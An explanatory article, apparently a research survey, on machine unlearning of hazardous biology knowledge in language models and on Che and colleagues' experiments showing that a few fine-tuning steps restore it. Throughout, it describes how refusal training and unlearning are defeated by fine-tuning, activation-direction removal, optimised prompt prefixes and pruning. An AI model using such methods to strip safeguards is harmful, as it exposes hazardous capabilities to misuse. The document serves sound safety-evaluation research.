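# Zora Che and coauthors on unlearning that a few fine-tuning steps undo

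## What unlearning and refusal training do to a language model

Machine unlearning is training meant to remove specified knowledge from a model while leaving its other abilities intact. Researchers first took it up for privacy, because a company that deletes a person's records from its databases may still run a model that memorised them. More recently, AI safety researchers have tried to use unlearning to remove knowledge about biological weapons and cyberattacks from language models. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried eight unlearning methods on hazardous biology and found that a few steps of further training restored much of the suppressed knowledge.

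### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Its weights are the numbers that determine how it computes these probabilities. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the Meta model Che and colleagues used in their experiments, has about eight billion weights. The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, while activations are the intermediate results the model computes for a particular text. The model is a stack of layers, and for each token, every layer passes a vector of several thousand numbers to the layer above. Papers on unlearning also call these vectors representations, latents or hidden states.

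Training changes the weights so as to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what its developers want. For a text $x$ of $T$ tokens and a model with weights $\theta$, the ordinary loss is

$$\ell(x;\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

which is small when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, that is, how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and then moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Developers first do this over trillions of tokens, in pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a small, chosen set of examples.

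One fine-tuning step is one update of the weights, computed from one batch of examples. The batch size is the number of examples in a batch, so a single pass through 1,600 examples takes 200 steps at a batch size of eight and 25 steps at a batch size of 64. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to how much text the model was trained on unless the batch size is also given.

Updating billions of weights takes a lot of memory, so many people use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. They freeze each original weight matrix $W$ and train two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the model computes with $W + BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, and together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than one per cent as many.

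### Refusal training and the case for unlearning

The usual safeguard against misuse is refusal training, in which developers fine-tune the model to decline harmful requests without trying to remove the knowledge behind the answers. A prompt that gets around the refusal, known as a jailbreak, can therefore still draw the answer out. Some people find jailbreaks by hand, and others use search algorithms. GCG, a widely used algorithm, repeatedly substitutes tokens in a prompt, guided by the model's gradients, until the model complies. Both approaches are input-space attacks because they change only the prompt.

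In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) began their case for unlearning with this weakness. If a model lacks the knowledge, they argued, no prompt can draw it out, and even a successful jailbreak produces nothing useful. They had in mind mainly companies that keep their weights private and sell access, because such a company can run unlearning as the last step before it puts a model online. They claimed less for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Unlearning would limit misuse of the model as released, but it would not address people who train the knowledge back in, a problem Li and colleagues left to later work.

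Refusal and unlearning can be hard to tell apart. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) count fine-tuning a model on sensitive questions paired with a fixed reply, such as "I don't know", as an unlearning method. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) uses a version of this method as a baseline. The reply alone doesn't reveal whether the model lacks the knowledge or has only learned to deny having it.

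The privacy literature uses a stricter standard. If a developer trained a model on a dataset $D$ and now wants it to lose the part $D_f$, the result should ideally be indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch on $D$ without $D_f$. Retraining meets this standard by construction, but *Shadow Unlearning* (2026) notes that it often requires too much computation to be feasible. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the existing model's weights to reduce the influence of the unwanted data. This takes far less computation but has no formal guarantees, so only testing can show how close the result is to the ideal.

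It is hard to define $D_f$ for hazardous biology because knowledge of virology, unlike a customer's records, is spread over an unknown number of papers, textbooks and web pages. Li and colleagues therefore wanted methods that generalise from a sample of hazardous texts to the whole subject. Barez and colleagues add that even perfect deletion might not be enough, because a model could reassemble a dangerous capability from harmless facts it kept.

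### The WMDP benchmark

To measure progress, Li and colleagues wrote the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, which has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants drafted the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The model's answer is the letter from A to D to which it assigns the highest probability, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, covers subjects such as the history of biological weapons, viral vectors, and research on making pathogens more transmissible.

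WMDP is a proxy by design, because a public list of questions about the most dangerous steps would have helped attackers. Li and colleagues instead asked about knowledge that precedes those steps, lies near them or forms a component of them, and they withheld every question that an expert flagged as sensitive. They used 122 of the withheld biology questions as a private check. Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight chat model, scored about as well on these as on WMDP-Bio, both before and after unlearning. That is good evidence for the proxy, though it comes from one model and one unlearning method. Che and colleagues found a looser relation between WMDP-Bio and a separate test of dual-use biology from the UK AI Security Institute, with a correlation of 0.64 between scores on the two.

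The multiple-choice format also limits the test. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. They do not take a high score as proof of danger, since a model can recall facts and still fail to combine them into a working plan. After unlearning, even a low score is less reliable, because the model may hold knowledge that its answers do not show. Researchers still use the benchmark. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) evaluates a new unlearning method on WMDP-Bio and its cybersecurity counterpart.

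### Gradient difference

Unlearning methods generally use a forget set, text whose content the model should lose, and a retain set, text on which the model should stay unchanged. The most direct approach is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to raise the loss on the forget set. Used alone, it tends to ruin the model, because the loss $-\log p$ grows without bound as the probability $p$ approaches zero, so further damage to the model can always raise it. Barez and colleagues note that the damage spreads to unrelated knowledge.

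Gradient difference adds a counterweight. Che and colleagues, who drew on *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (2022), trained models to maximise the gap between the loss on the forget set and the loss on the retain set. Written as a quantity to minimise, with $\beta$ setting the strength of the unlearning term, this is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\big[\ell(x;\theta)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\big[\ell(x;\theta)\big].$$

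Each training step makes the hazardous texts less probable and the harmless ones more probable. But the forget term can decrease without limit, and a retain set covers only a small part of what a model can do.

Li and colleagues found that LLMU, a related method, made a model lose its fluency while keeping most of its knowledge of biology. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) describes LLMU as gradient ascent combined with, among other things, a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set. On Zephyr-7B, LLMU lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy only from 63.7 to 59.5 per cent. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell from 58.1 to 44.7 per cent, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.33 to 1.00.

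### RMU

Li and colleagues' own method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning or RMU, leaves the output probabilities out of the loss and works on activations. It starts with two copies of the model, one frozen and one to train. The researchers pick a layer $\ell$ and draw a random vector $\mathbf{u}$ of length one, which stays the same throughout training. For a text $x$ of $L$ tokens, let $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ and $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ be the two copies' activations at layer $\ell$ for token $t$. The forget loss is

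$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t \in x}\left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\|_2^2\right]$$

and the retain loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t \in x}\left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\|_2^2\right].$$

Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$. On hazardous text, the forget loss pushes the activations towards $c\,\mathbf{u}$, a vector with a meaningless direction and a length set by $c$. Li and colleagues chose $c$ to make the activations unusually large, because their experiments suggested that later layers then have trouble processing them. On harmless text, the retain loss keeps the activations close to those of the frozen copy, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. Both losses have a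 minimum of zero, unlike the forget term in gradient difference, so training has a point at which to stop. Li and colleagues also found that updating only three layers, $\ell$ and the two before it, was enough.

For biology, the forget set consisted of research papers related to the WMDP-Bio questions, and the questions themselves played no part in training. The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues had gathered harmless biology texts for the purpose but got better results from material quite unlike the forget set, since closely related texts tended to teach the unlearned knowledge again. They applied RMU to three open-weight models, with these accuracies in per cent:

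| Model | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 31.2 | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 | 30.7 | 72.6 | 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 | 34.0 | 68.2 | 67.1 |

RMU lowered overall MMLU accuracy only slightly, but accuracy on the virology and computer security questions fell steeply, which means that RMU also removed introductory material that students and defenders use. Wikipedia articles on general subjects give the method little information for distinguishing hazardous virology from ordinary virology.

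Li and colleagues looked for leftover knowledge in two ways. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from the activations, and the probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. They also ran GCG against the original and unlearned versions of Yi-34B. It broke the original model's refusals in fewer than 50 optimisation steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. The GCG trial used only one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt, so the evidence comes mainly from the probes, and a linear probe can miss knowledge stored in a more complicated form.

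Li and colleagues themselves conceded that RMU, which alters three layers, perhaps "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". A LessWrong post, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing a model's activations with and without RMU. On hazardous prompts, the activations diverged sharply at the layer the loss targets, where those of the RMU model also jumped in size. The post's interpretation is that the model adds a large "junk" vector whenever the context is hazardous.

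### The other methods

Che and colleagues compared gradient difference and RMU with six more methods. One of them, TAR, trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. The other five mostly work on activations, as RMU does:

- RMU with latent adversarial training (RMU+LAT) applies the RMU loss while an adversary perturbs the model's activations on the forget set, so that the unlearning has to hold up under interference.
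- RepNoise, short for representation noising, trains the model until its activations on harmful text resemble random Gaussian noise.
- ELM, or erasure of language memory, trains the model to respond on the forgotten subject as a model without the knowledge would.
- Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, turns the activations that hazardous topics evoke until they are orthogonal, or at right angles, to what they were.
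- PB&J (PullBack & proJect) finds projections of the activations that do the most harm to performance on the forget set and disturb the model's output on a broad retain set as little as possible.

All of these methods adjust a model that has already learned the material, and the adjustment is small next to the original training. Che and colleagues used 1,600 forget-set examples of at most 512 tokens each, or at most about 820,000 tokens in total, while pretraining uses trillions. When they applied RMU to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they trained only three of its 32 layers. For gradient difference, ELM and representation rerouting, they used LoRA, which keeps every original weight matrix and adds a low-rank correction to it. The two loss functions above also do not measure whether the knowledge is gone. Gradient difference lowers its loss by making the forget texts improbable, and RMU lowers its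 loss by moving the activations at one layer towards a random vector. A model can meet either condition while much of the biology remains in its weights.

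## Evidence before 2025 that unlearning and safety training were shallow

Refusal training was the first safeguard to fail this way. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on ten conversations in which an assistant complied with a harmful request. The models were Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights are private but which customers could fine-tune through a paid service. The researchers then gave each model 330 different harmful instructions, covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the replies for harm from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst grade rose from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 50.0 per cent for Llama. The GPT-3.5 run cost less than 20 cents. The Llama run took five fine-tuning steps, one for each pass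 over the ten examples, which fitted in a single batch.

Ten conversations cannot teach a model how to answer hundreds of unrelated requests, so the models must already have been able to answer them. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training had made only "relatively surface-level changes". Screening customers' data for harmful content would not solve the problem, because harmless data also weakened the training. Ten examples with no harmful content, which trained the models to put obedience first, raised the harmfulness rate from zero to as much as 87.3 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1 per cent for Llama. Even one pass through Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent.

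Larger models were no safer from fine-tuning. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the model on a single GPU for under 200 dollars. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful prompts, and the fine-tuned version refused five. MMLU accuracy went from 62 to 63 per cent, so the model kept its general abilities. The weakness has persisted. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ten harmful examples were enough for attacks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to succeed 72 to 79 per cent of the time.

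### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied how fine-tuning changes small models whose abilities they controlled. They trained a model to count letters in a string, mostly the letter *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, *b* always appeared exactly once more than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one. After fine-tuning, the model counted *a* poorly, but if the learning rate had been small (small changes to the weights at each step), deleting just 5 to 15 neurons improved its count of *a* again. Jain and colleagues call what fine-tuning added a "wrapper". In their account, the old capability $f$ still runs, and fine-tuning only adds a small function $g$ on top, so the model computes $g(f(x))$.

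They found a similar pattern in small language models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. In 30 steps, the share of stories with a twist rose from 12 to 56 per cent in one model, and from 12 to 31 per cent in a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. These are toy models, and larger learning rates changed their internal computations more. The experiments show that fine-tuning can leave a capability almost intact while hiding it from anyone who looks only at the output, but they don't show how often this happens in large models.

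### Łucki and colleagues' attacks on unlearned models

Li and colleagues listed protection against malicious fine-tuning through a company's own service among the benefits of unlearning. But when they unlearned cybersecurity in Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, and then fine-tuned it on the forget set until the loss levelled off, its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered. The forget set is full of the material the model was supposed to have lost, so the model may have recovered old knowledge or learned the subject again.

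In September 2024, Łucki, Wei and colleagues reduced this ambiguity in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* by fine-tuning on texts that had little to do with the test questions. They compared three altered versions of Zephyr-7B. The first was the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released. The second was a refusal baseline trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one reply over another. The preferred reply to a hazardous question was a refusal, and the rejected one was the correct answer.

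The third version used negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method that keeps only the rejected answers. Let $r$ be the probability the model now gives to such an answer, divided by the probability the original model gave it. For a positive constant $\gamma$, the forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 + r^{\gamma})\big].$$

The loss approaches zero as $r$ does, whereas the loss in gradient ascent has no lower bound. Łucki and colleagues added a retain loss to preserve the model's other abilities.

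The main attack used ten examples from a retain set of general biology papers, which Li and colleagues had selected to exclude the forget set and hazardous topics. Three passes with a batch size of one took 30 fine-tuning steps. The table gives percentage accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where the original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
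| Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Removing one direction per layer from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Adding an optimised prefix to the prompt | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting selected weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |

After fine-tuning on ten general biology papers, the RMU model's accuracy on the 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions rose from 29.9 to 61.6 per cent, or about 400 more correct answers. The papers could hardly have supplied those answers. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models recovered fully.

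Removing directions from the activations is even stronger evidence, because it involves no training and leaves the weights unchanged. At each layer, Łucki and colleagues computed the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on hazardous questions, then removed the component along that direction while the model ran. The RMU model then scored slightly above the original. Directions computed from the RMU model alone, which an attacker could find without the original model, still raised its accuracy to as much as 54.6 per cent. This fits the junk-vector interpretation of RMU.

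Changing the prompt also recovered accuracy. GCG had failed in Li and colleagues' trial, but Łucki and colleagues adapted it to RMU and found prompt prefixes that worked across many questions. However, the prefixes that raised accuracy most did not always restore the model's ability to hold a conversation.

Łucki and colleagues found that the same kinds of attack worked on unlearned models and a refusal-trained one, and RMU scored higher than the refusal baseline under every attack in their table. Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples restored about 92 per cent of the accuracy that RMU had removed, compared with 80 per cent for DPO and 66 per cent for NPO. Unlearning was supposed to leave a jailbroken model with nothing to reveal, so these results led them to question whether it had any practical advantage over safety training.

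The comparison is rough, because the researchers fine-tuned the RMU model on plain text and the other two on multiple-choice questions. RMU also did better than DPO when they tried to read answers from the models' intermediate layers, which gave 31.8 per cent accuracy for RMU and 48.2 per cent for DPO. Li and colleagues had been reassured when their linear probes found little in the activations, but knowledge can be absent there and still be in the weights. NPO resisted most attacks best, and Łucki and colleagues saw "signs of deep unlearning" in it, but it lowered MMLU accuracy from 58.1 to 52.1 per cent, while RMU lowered it by only one point.

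### Hidden and removed knowledge

A model that has lost its knowledge of virology and a model that has the knowledge but doesn't use it can both score 25 per cent on WMDP-Bio. An attacker has to get the information from somewhere else if it is gone from the weights. But if it is only hidden, the model is safe only as long as nobody finds a way to reach it, and testers can try only some of the possible ways.

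Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave this distinction a precise form in October 2024. Their example is the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948. Suppose that it had been 1949, and that the model had learned that instead. If unlearning really removes the fact, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning process. Removal then means

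$$I(U(\theta);Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. It is zero when even a perfect analyst with the weights could do no better than guess. The definition covers only facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger designed a test for it:

1. They collect facts that are independent of one another, so that knowing some of them does not help with the rest.
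2. They apply unlearning to all the facts.
3. They split the facts at random into a set $T$ of 628 and a set $V$ of 157.
4. They retrain the unlearned model on $T$.
5. They test it on $V$.

If unlearning has suppressed the whole subject, retraining on $T$ may lift the suppression for $V$ as well. The argument that the answers were still in the weights has three premises:

1. The facts in $T$ neither contain the answers to $V$ nor give any clue to them.
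2. What the retrained model knows can come only from its weights before retraining and from the retraining data.
3. After retraining, the model does much better on $V$ than guessing would allow.

It follows that the unlearned weights held information about the answers. Information theory makes the step exact. Write $W$ for the unlearned weights, $W'$ for the retrained weights and $Y$ for an answer in $V$. Since retraining computes $W'$ from $W$, $T$ and some random numbers,

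$$I(W';Y) \le I(W,T;Y) = I(W;Y) + I(T;Y \mid W).$$

The last term measures how much someone who already has the weights $W$ can learn about the answer from $T$. If it is zero, any information about the answer in the retrained model must have been in $W$.

The first premise is the easiest to doubt, and Deeb and Roger worked hardest to support it. They cut the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP to 785 by discarding any that resembled one another. They grouped MMLU by subject so that $T$ and $V$ came from different fields. A third dataset asked for the years of twentieth-century events, and a fourth for the birth years of people with randomly generated names. No birth year in the fourth dataset can help with another, and a model that had never learned them reached at most 31.2 per cent accuracy after retraining. The other datasets support the premise less well, because a model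 might use its remaining general knowledge to narrow down the choices.

### What retraining recovered

Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5 per cent. They performed unlearning on plain statements of the facts, and used multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing. To summarise the results, they defined

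$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}.$$

Retraining both models prevents practice with the question format from being counted as recovered knowledge. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with all three methods. Stronger unlearning did not prevent recovery. On the dataset of historical years, the researchers applied RMU so strongly that retain accuracy fell to 25 per cent, but accuracy on $V$ was still high after retraining.

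A recovery rate of zero is not the natural baseline, because a model with no knowledge still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. Suppose the original model scores 80 per cent after retraining. Pure guessing then gives a recovery rate of $25/80$, or 31 per cent. A rate of 88 per cent corresponds to an accuracy of 70.4 per cent, so the share of above-chance accuracy that came back is

$$\frac{70.4 - 25}{80 - 25} \approx 83\ \text{per cent}.$$

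If the original model scored 60 per cent, guessing would give a recovery rate of 42 per cent, and a rate of 88 per cent would mean that 79 per cent of the above-chance accuracy had returned. The 88 per cent figure therefore somewhat overstates the recovery, but most of the knowledge still came back. Deeb and Roger also reported the best accuracy across several learning rates and numbers of passes, which favours the attacker, as a safety test should.

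The birthdays were an exception. They could not have been in Llama's pretraining data, so Deeb and Roger first added them by fine-tuning. After unlearning with gradient difference or wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35 per cent, close to chance, but after RMU it was still high. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored more shallowly and are easier to erase, as the work of Jain and colleagues would suggest. If so, tests that fine-tune a model on invented facts and then unlearn them may overestimate how well a method works on knowledge from pretraining. The evidence comes from a single dataset, and the result is sensitive to how that dataset is built. In an earlier version, some names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the information.

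Deeb and Roger checked that the test can find well-hidden knowledge by building a model that was certain to contain some. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and ran unlearning on the second half. They also made it keep other birthdays, so that it had to suppress particular people's dates rather than the whole subject. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell from 98 to 35 per cent, and retraining raised it to 83 per cent.

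Even so, they caution that a failed recovery does not prove removal. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on $T$ might uncover the facts in $T$ and leave those in $V$ hidden. They also concede that safety may not require removal if the knowledge is hard enough to reach. They prefer the stricter standard of removal because it is difficult to measure how hard knowledge is to reach, and researchers have often overestimated how well models resist jailbreaks.

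## The experiment by Che and coauthors

By late 2024 several teams had recovered unlearned knowledge, but each used its own models, unlearning methods and attacks, so the results were hard to compare. Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to one model and ran the same eleven attacks on every version. They also asked whether tampering with a model could help testers evaluate it even if outsiders can only prompt it.

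The second question goes back to Stephen Casper of MIT, who had proposed "generalized" adversarial testing, in which testers may change a model's weights and activations as well as its prompts. There are more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, so testers can try only a tiny share of possible prompts, and the worst behaviour they find is a lower limit on how badly the model can behave. Engineers often design a structure to carry several times its expected load, and Casper argued that a model should likewise withstand harsher attacks than it will meet in use. For open-weight models, attacks that change the weights are a realistic threat, since anyone can make such changes. Yet Meta reported no tampering attacks in its adversarial testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3.

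Zora Che, of the University of Maryland, worked on the project as a fellow of MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. Che, Casper and colleagues reported the first results in a NeurIPS 2024 workshop paper, *Model Manipulation Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Unlearning*. They found that LoRA fine-tuning could undo the best unlearning methods within 50 steps. The preprint of February 2025 lowered the figure to 16 steps. It also had three more authors, two of them from the UK AI Security Institute, which contributed a private attack. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the final version later that year.

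### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each of the eight methods and saved eight evenly spaced checkpoints per method. The resulting 64 models had unlearned hazardous biology to different degrees. They added a TAR model that the method's inventors had already released, for a total of 65.

Five of the attacks were input-space attacks. Two of them, GCG and AutoPrompt, work in much the same way. BEAST searches for added text to which the model assigns high probability. In PAIR, a second language model proposes an addition to the prompt and revises it according to the results. The fifth attack used a prompt that the researchers wrote by hand.

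The other six were model tampering attacks. Two added an optimised disturbance to the activations, one where the tokens enter the model and one at the fifth layer. A third, pruning, deleted the 15 per cent of weights that seemed to matter least. The last three fine-tuned the model: one used LoRA on Wikipedia articles, one used LoRA on biology papers, and one updated all the weights on biology papers.

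Each attack had to use the same prompt addition or altered model for the whole test, because an attack tailored to a single question could force the model to pick the right multiple-choice answer without recovering any knowledge. Fine-tuning took far less computation than GCG, an automated search for prompts. By the researchers' count, a fine-tuning run took between one and 16 forward passes through the model and as many backward passes, while GCG needed at least 5,120 forward passes.

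### The unlearning score

A method can lower WMDP-Bio accuracy simply by ruining the model. Che and colleagues therefore subtracted the loss of general ability from the loss of hazardous knowledge. For an original model $M$ and an unlearned model $M'$, the unlearning score is

$$S_{\text{unlearn}}(M') = \frac{\big[S_{\text{WMDP}}(M) - S_{\text{WMDP}}(M')\big] - \big[S_{\text{utility}}(M) - S_{\text{utility}}(M')\big]}{S_{\text{WMDP}}(M) - S_{\text{WMDP}}(\text{rand})}.$$

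Here $S_{\text{WMDP}}$ is accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and "rand" means random guessing. Utility is a weighted average of three tests, each on a scale from 0 to 1. MMLU and AGIEval, both multiple-choice, count for a quarter each. MT-Bench counts for half because it is the only one that requires the model to write fluently. The original model scores 0 by definition, and a model that guesses randomly on WMDP-Bio but has lost no utility scores 1.

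Representation rerouting had the highest score. It lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26, a fall of 0.44. Utility before and after was

$$\tfrac14(0.64) + \tfrac14(0.41) + \tfrac12(0.78) = 0.6525,$$

$$\tfrac14(0.61) + \tfrac14(0.44) + \tfrac12(0.76) = 0.6425.$$

The model lost 0.01 in utility, and the gap between the original accuracy and guessing was $0.70 - 0.25 = 0.45$, so the score is

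$$\frac{0.44 - 0.01}{0.45} \approx 0.96.$$

Gradient difference lowered accuracy to exactly 0.25, but it also lowered MT-Bench from 0.78 to 0.13, and its score was only 0.17. The formula does not include attacks. A score of 0.96 means that the knowledge no longer shows in ordinary use and the rest of the model still works.

### Accuracy after the attacks

For each method, Che and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the highest unlearning score and reported its accuracy after the most successful attack of each kind. The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy in per cent. Unlearning lowered accuracy from the original 70 per cent, and the last column gives the share of that loss that tampering restored. K-FADE is the published version's name for PB&J.

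| Method | Unlearning score | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 70 | 75 | 71 | – |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 25 | 27 | 67 | 93% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26 | 34 | 57 | 70% |
| RMU+LAT | 0.73 | 32 | 39 | 64 | 84% |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29 | 30 | 65 | 88% |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24 | 38 | 71 | All |
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 26 | 28 | 66 | 91% |
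| TAR | 0.09 | 28 | 29 | 36 | 19% |
| K-FADE | 0.85 | 31 | 32 | 64 | 85% |

Prompt attacks recovered little. They raised accuracy by 14 points against ELM, seven or eight against the two versions of RMU, and at most two against the other five methods. They also raised the original model's accuracy by five points, so part of these gains may come from better test-taking rather than recovered knowledge. Someone who tested representation rerouting only with prompts would have measured 28 per cent accuracy, close to guessing, whereas tampering brought the same model to 66 per cent.

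RMU resisted recovery best among the methods that left a usable model, but recovery can exceed the 70 per cent measured here. Łucki and colleagues had used ten general biology papers to restore about 92 per cent of the accuracy that RMU removed from Zephyr-7B.

Only TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, kept most of the knowledge suppressed. But its MT-Bench score was 0.12, and Che and colleagues dismissed its robustness as "unremarkable" in a model that could barely write. Poor fluency cannot be the whole explanation, because the gradient difference model was just as damaged and still regained 93 per cent. It is also uncertain how much knowledge an attack can recover from TAR. The largest gain in the table is eight points, but Che and colleagues write elsewhere that one of nine fine-tuning runs gained more than ten.

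### One step on harmless biology

The shortest run was one fine-tuning step that updated all the weights. Its batch held 64 texts of at most 512 tokens each, taken from the WMDP retain set of non-hazardous biology papers. For six of the eight methods, that step raised WMDP-Bio accuracy by more than 25 percentage points.

A gain of that size means at least 318 more correct answers on the 1,273 questions, or about five for every text in the batch. As with the ten papers that Łucki and colleagues used, the texts could hardly have supplied so many answers, and most must already have been in the weights. Runs on the forget set are weaker evidence because they might have taught the material afresh. A likely explanation is that unlearning had taught the models to process biology text badly, and that a single correction on ordinary biology reversed much of this.

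The inference would be stronger if Che and colleagues had tested a control model that had never learned hazardous biology. If the same 64 texts had raised that model's score by only a few points, relearning could account for only a few points in the unlearned models too. Their attacks raised the original Llama's accuracy by as little as one point, but the original had already learned the material, so this doesn't show how much a model that hadn't would have gained.

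A second limitation of WMDP-Bio is that a model can score higher by regaining knowledge of ordinary biology, which helps it rule out wrong options. Unlearning can damage that knowledge too, as RMU did, so part of the 25 points may reflect its recovery. And because the test is multiple-choice, the result doesn't establish that the model could again explain a hazardous procedure in its own words.

### The 16-step limit

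Che and colleagues write that all their fine-tuning runs on unlearned models stayed within 16 steps and 128 examples. Their appendix contradicts this. It lists nine runs:

| Weights updated | Training texts | Examples | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Forget set | 400 | 25 |
| All | Forget set | 64 | 16 |
| All | Retain set | 64 | 2 |
| All | Retain set | 64 | 1 |
| LoRA | Forget set | 400 | 50 |
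| LoRA | Retain set | 400 | 50 |
| LoRA | Forget set | 64 | 16 |
| LoRA | Retain set | 64 | 16 |
| LoRA | Wikipedia | 400 | 50 |

Five of the nine runs fit the stated limit. The 25-step entry does not match its settings, since two passes through 400 examples at a batch size of 16 take 50 steps. This may be because the list mixes new runs with older ones, as 50 steps of LoRA was the workshop paper's headline result. The figure of 128 examples probably counts 64 texts twice, since 16 steps at a batch size of eight cover 128 examples.

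This problem does not affect the one-step result. For six methods, a run well inside the limit recovered over 25 points, which is more than half of what was lost, since no method had removed more than 46. The larger figures are less certain. Che and colleagues also report that they could recover more than 30 points from every method that preserved general ability. That figure and the column for the best tampering attack both take the maximum over several runs, so they may depend on the longer ones. The results for fine-tuning on Wikipedia all come from a 50-step run.

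The discrepancy matters little to a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights, because 400 texts of 512 tokens come to about 205,000 tokens, still a trivial amount of training. It matters more for comparing methods, because a defence that survives 16 steps may fail at 50. The number of steps also exaggerates the difference between the shortest runs and the others. The one-step run used 64 texts once and the 16-step runs used 64 texts twice, so the one-step run processed half as much text in a sixteenth of the steps.

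All 65 models are derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Che and colleagues acknowledge that other models may behave differently. *TamperBench* (2026) is a toolkit for running such comparisons under common rules, with a range of attacks and defences. It measures general ability after tampering as well as before, which is useful because an attacker gains little from a model that answers test questions but can no longer write.

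### Models trained to refuse

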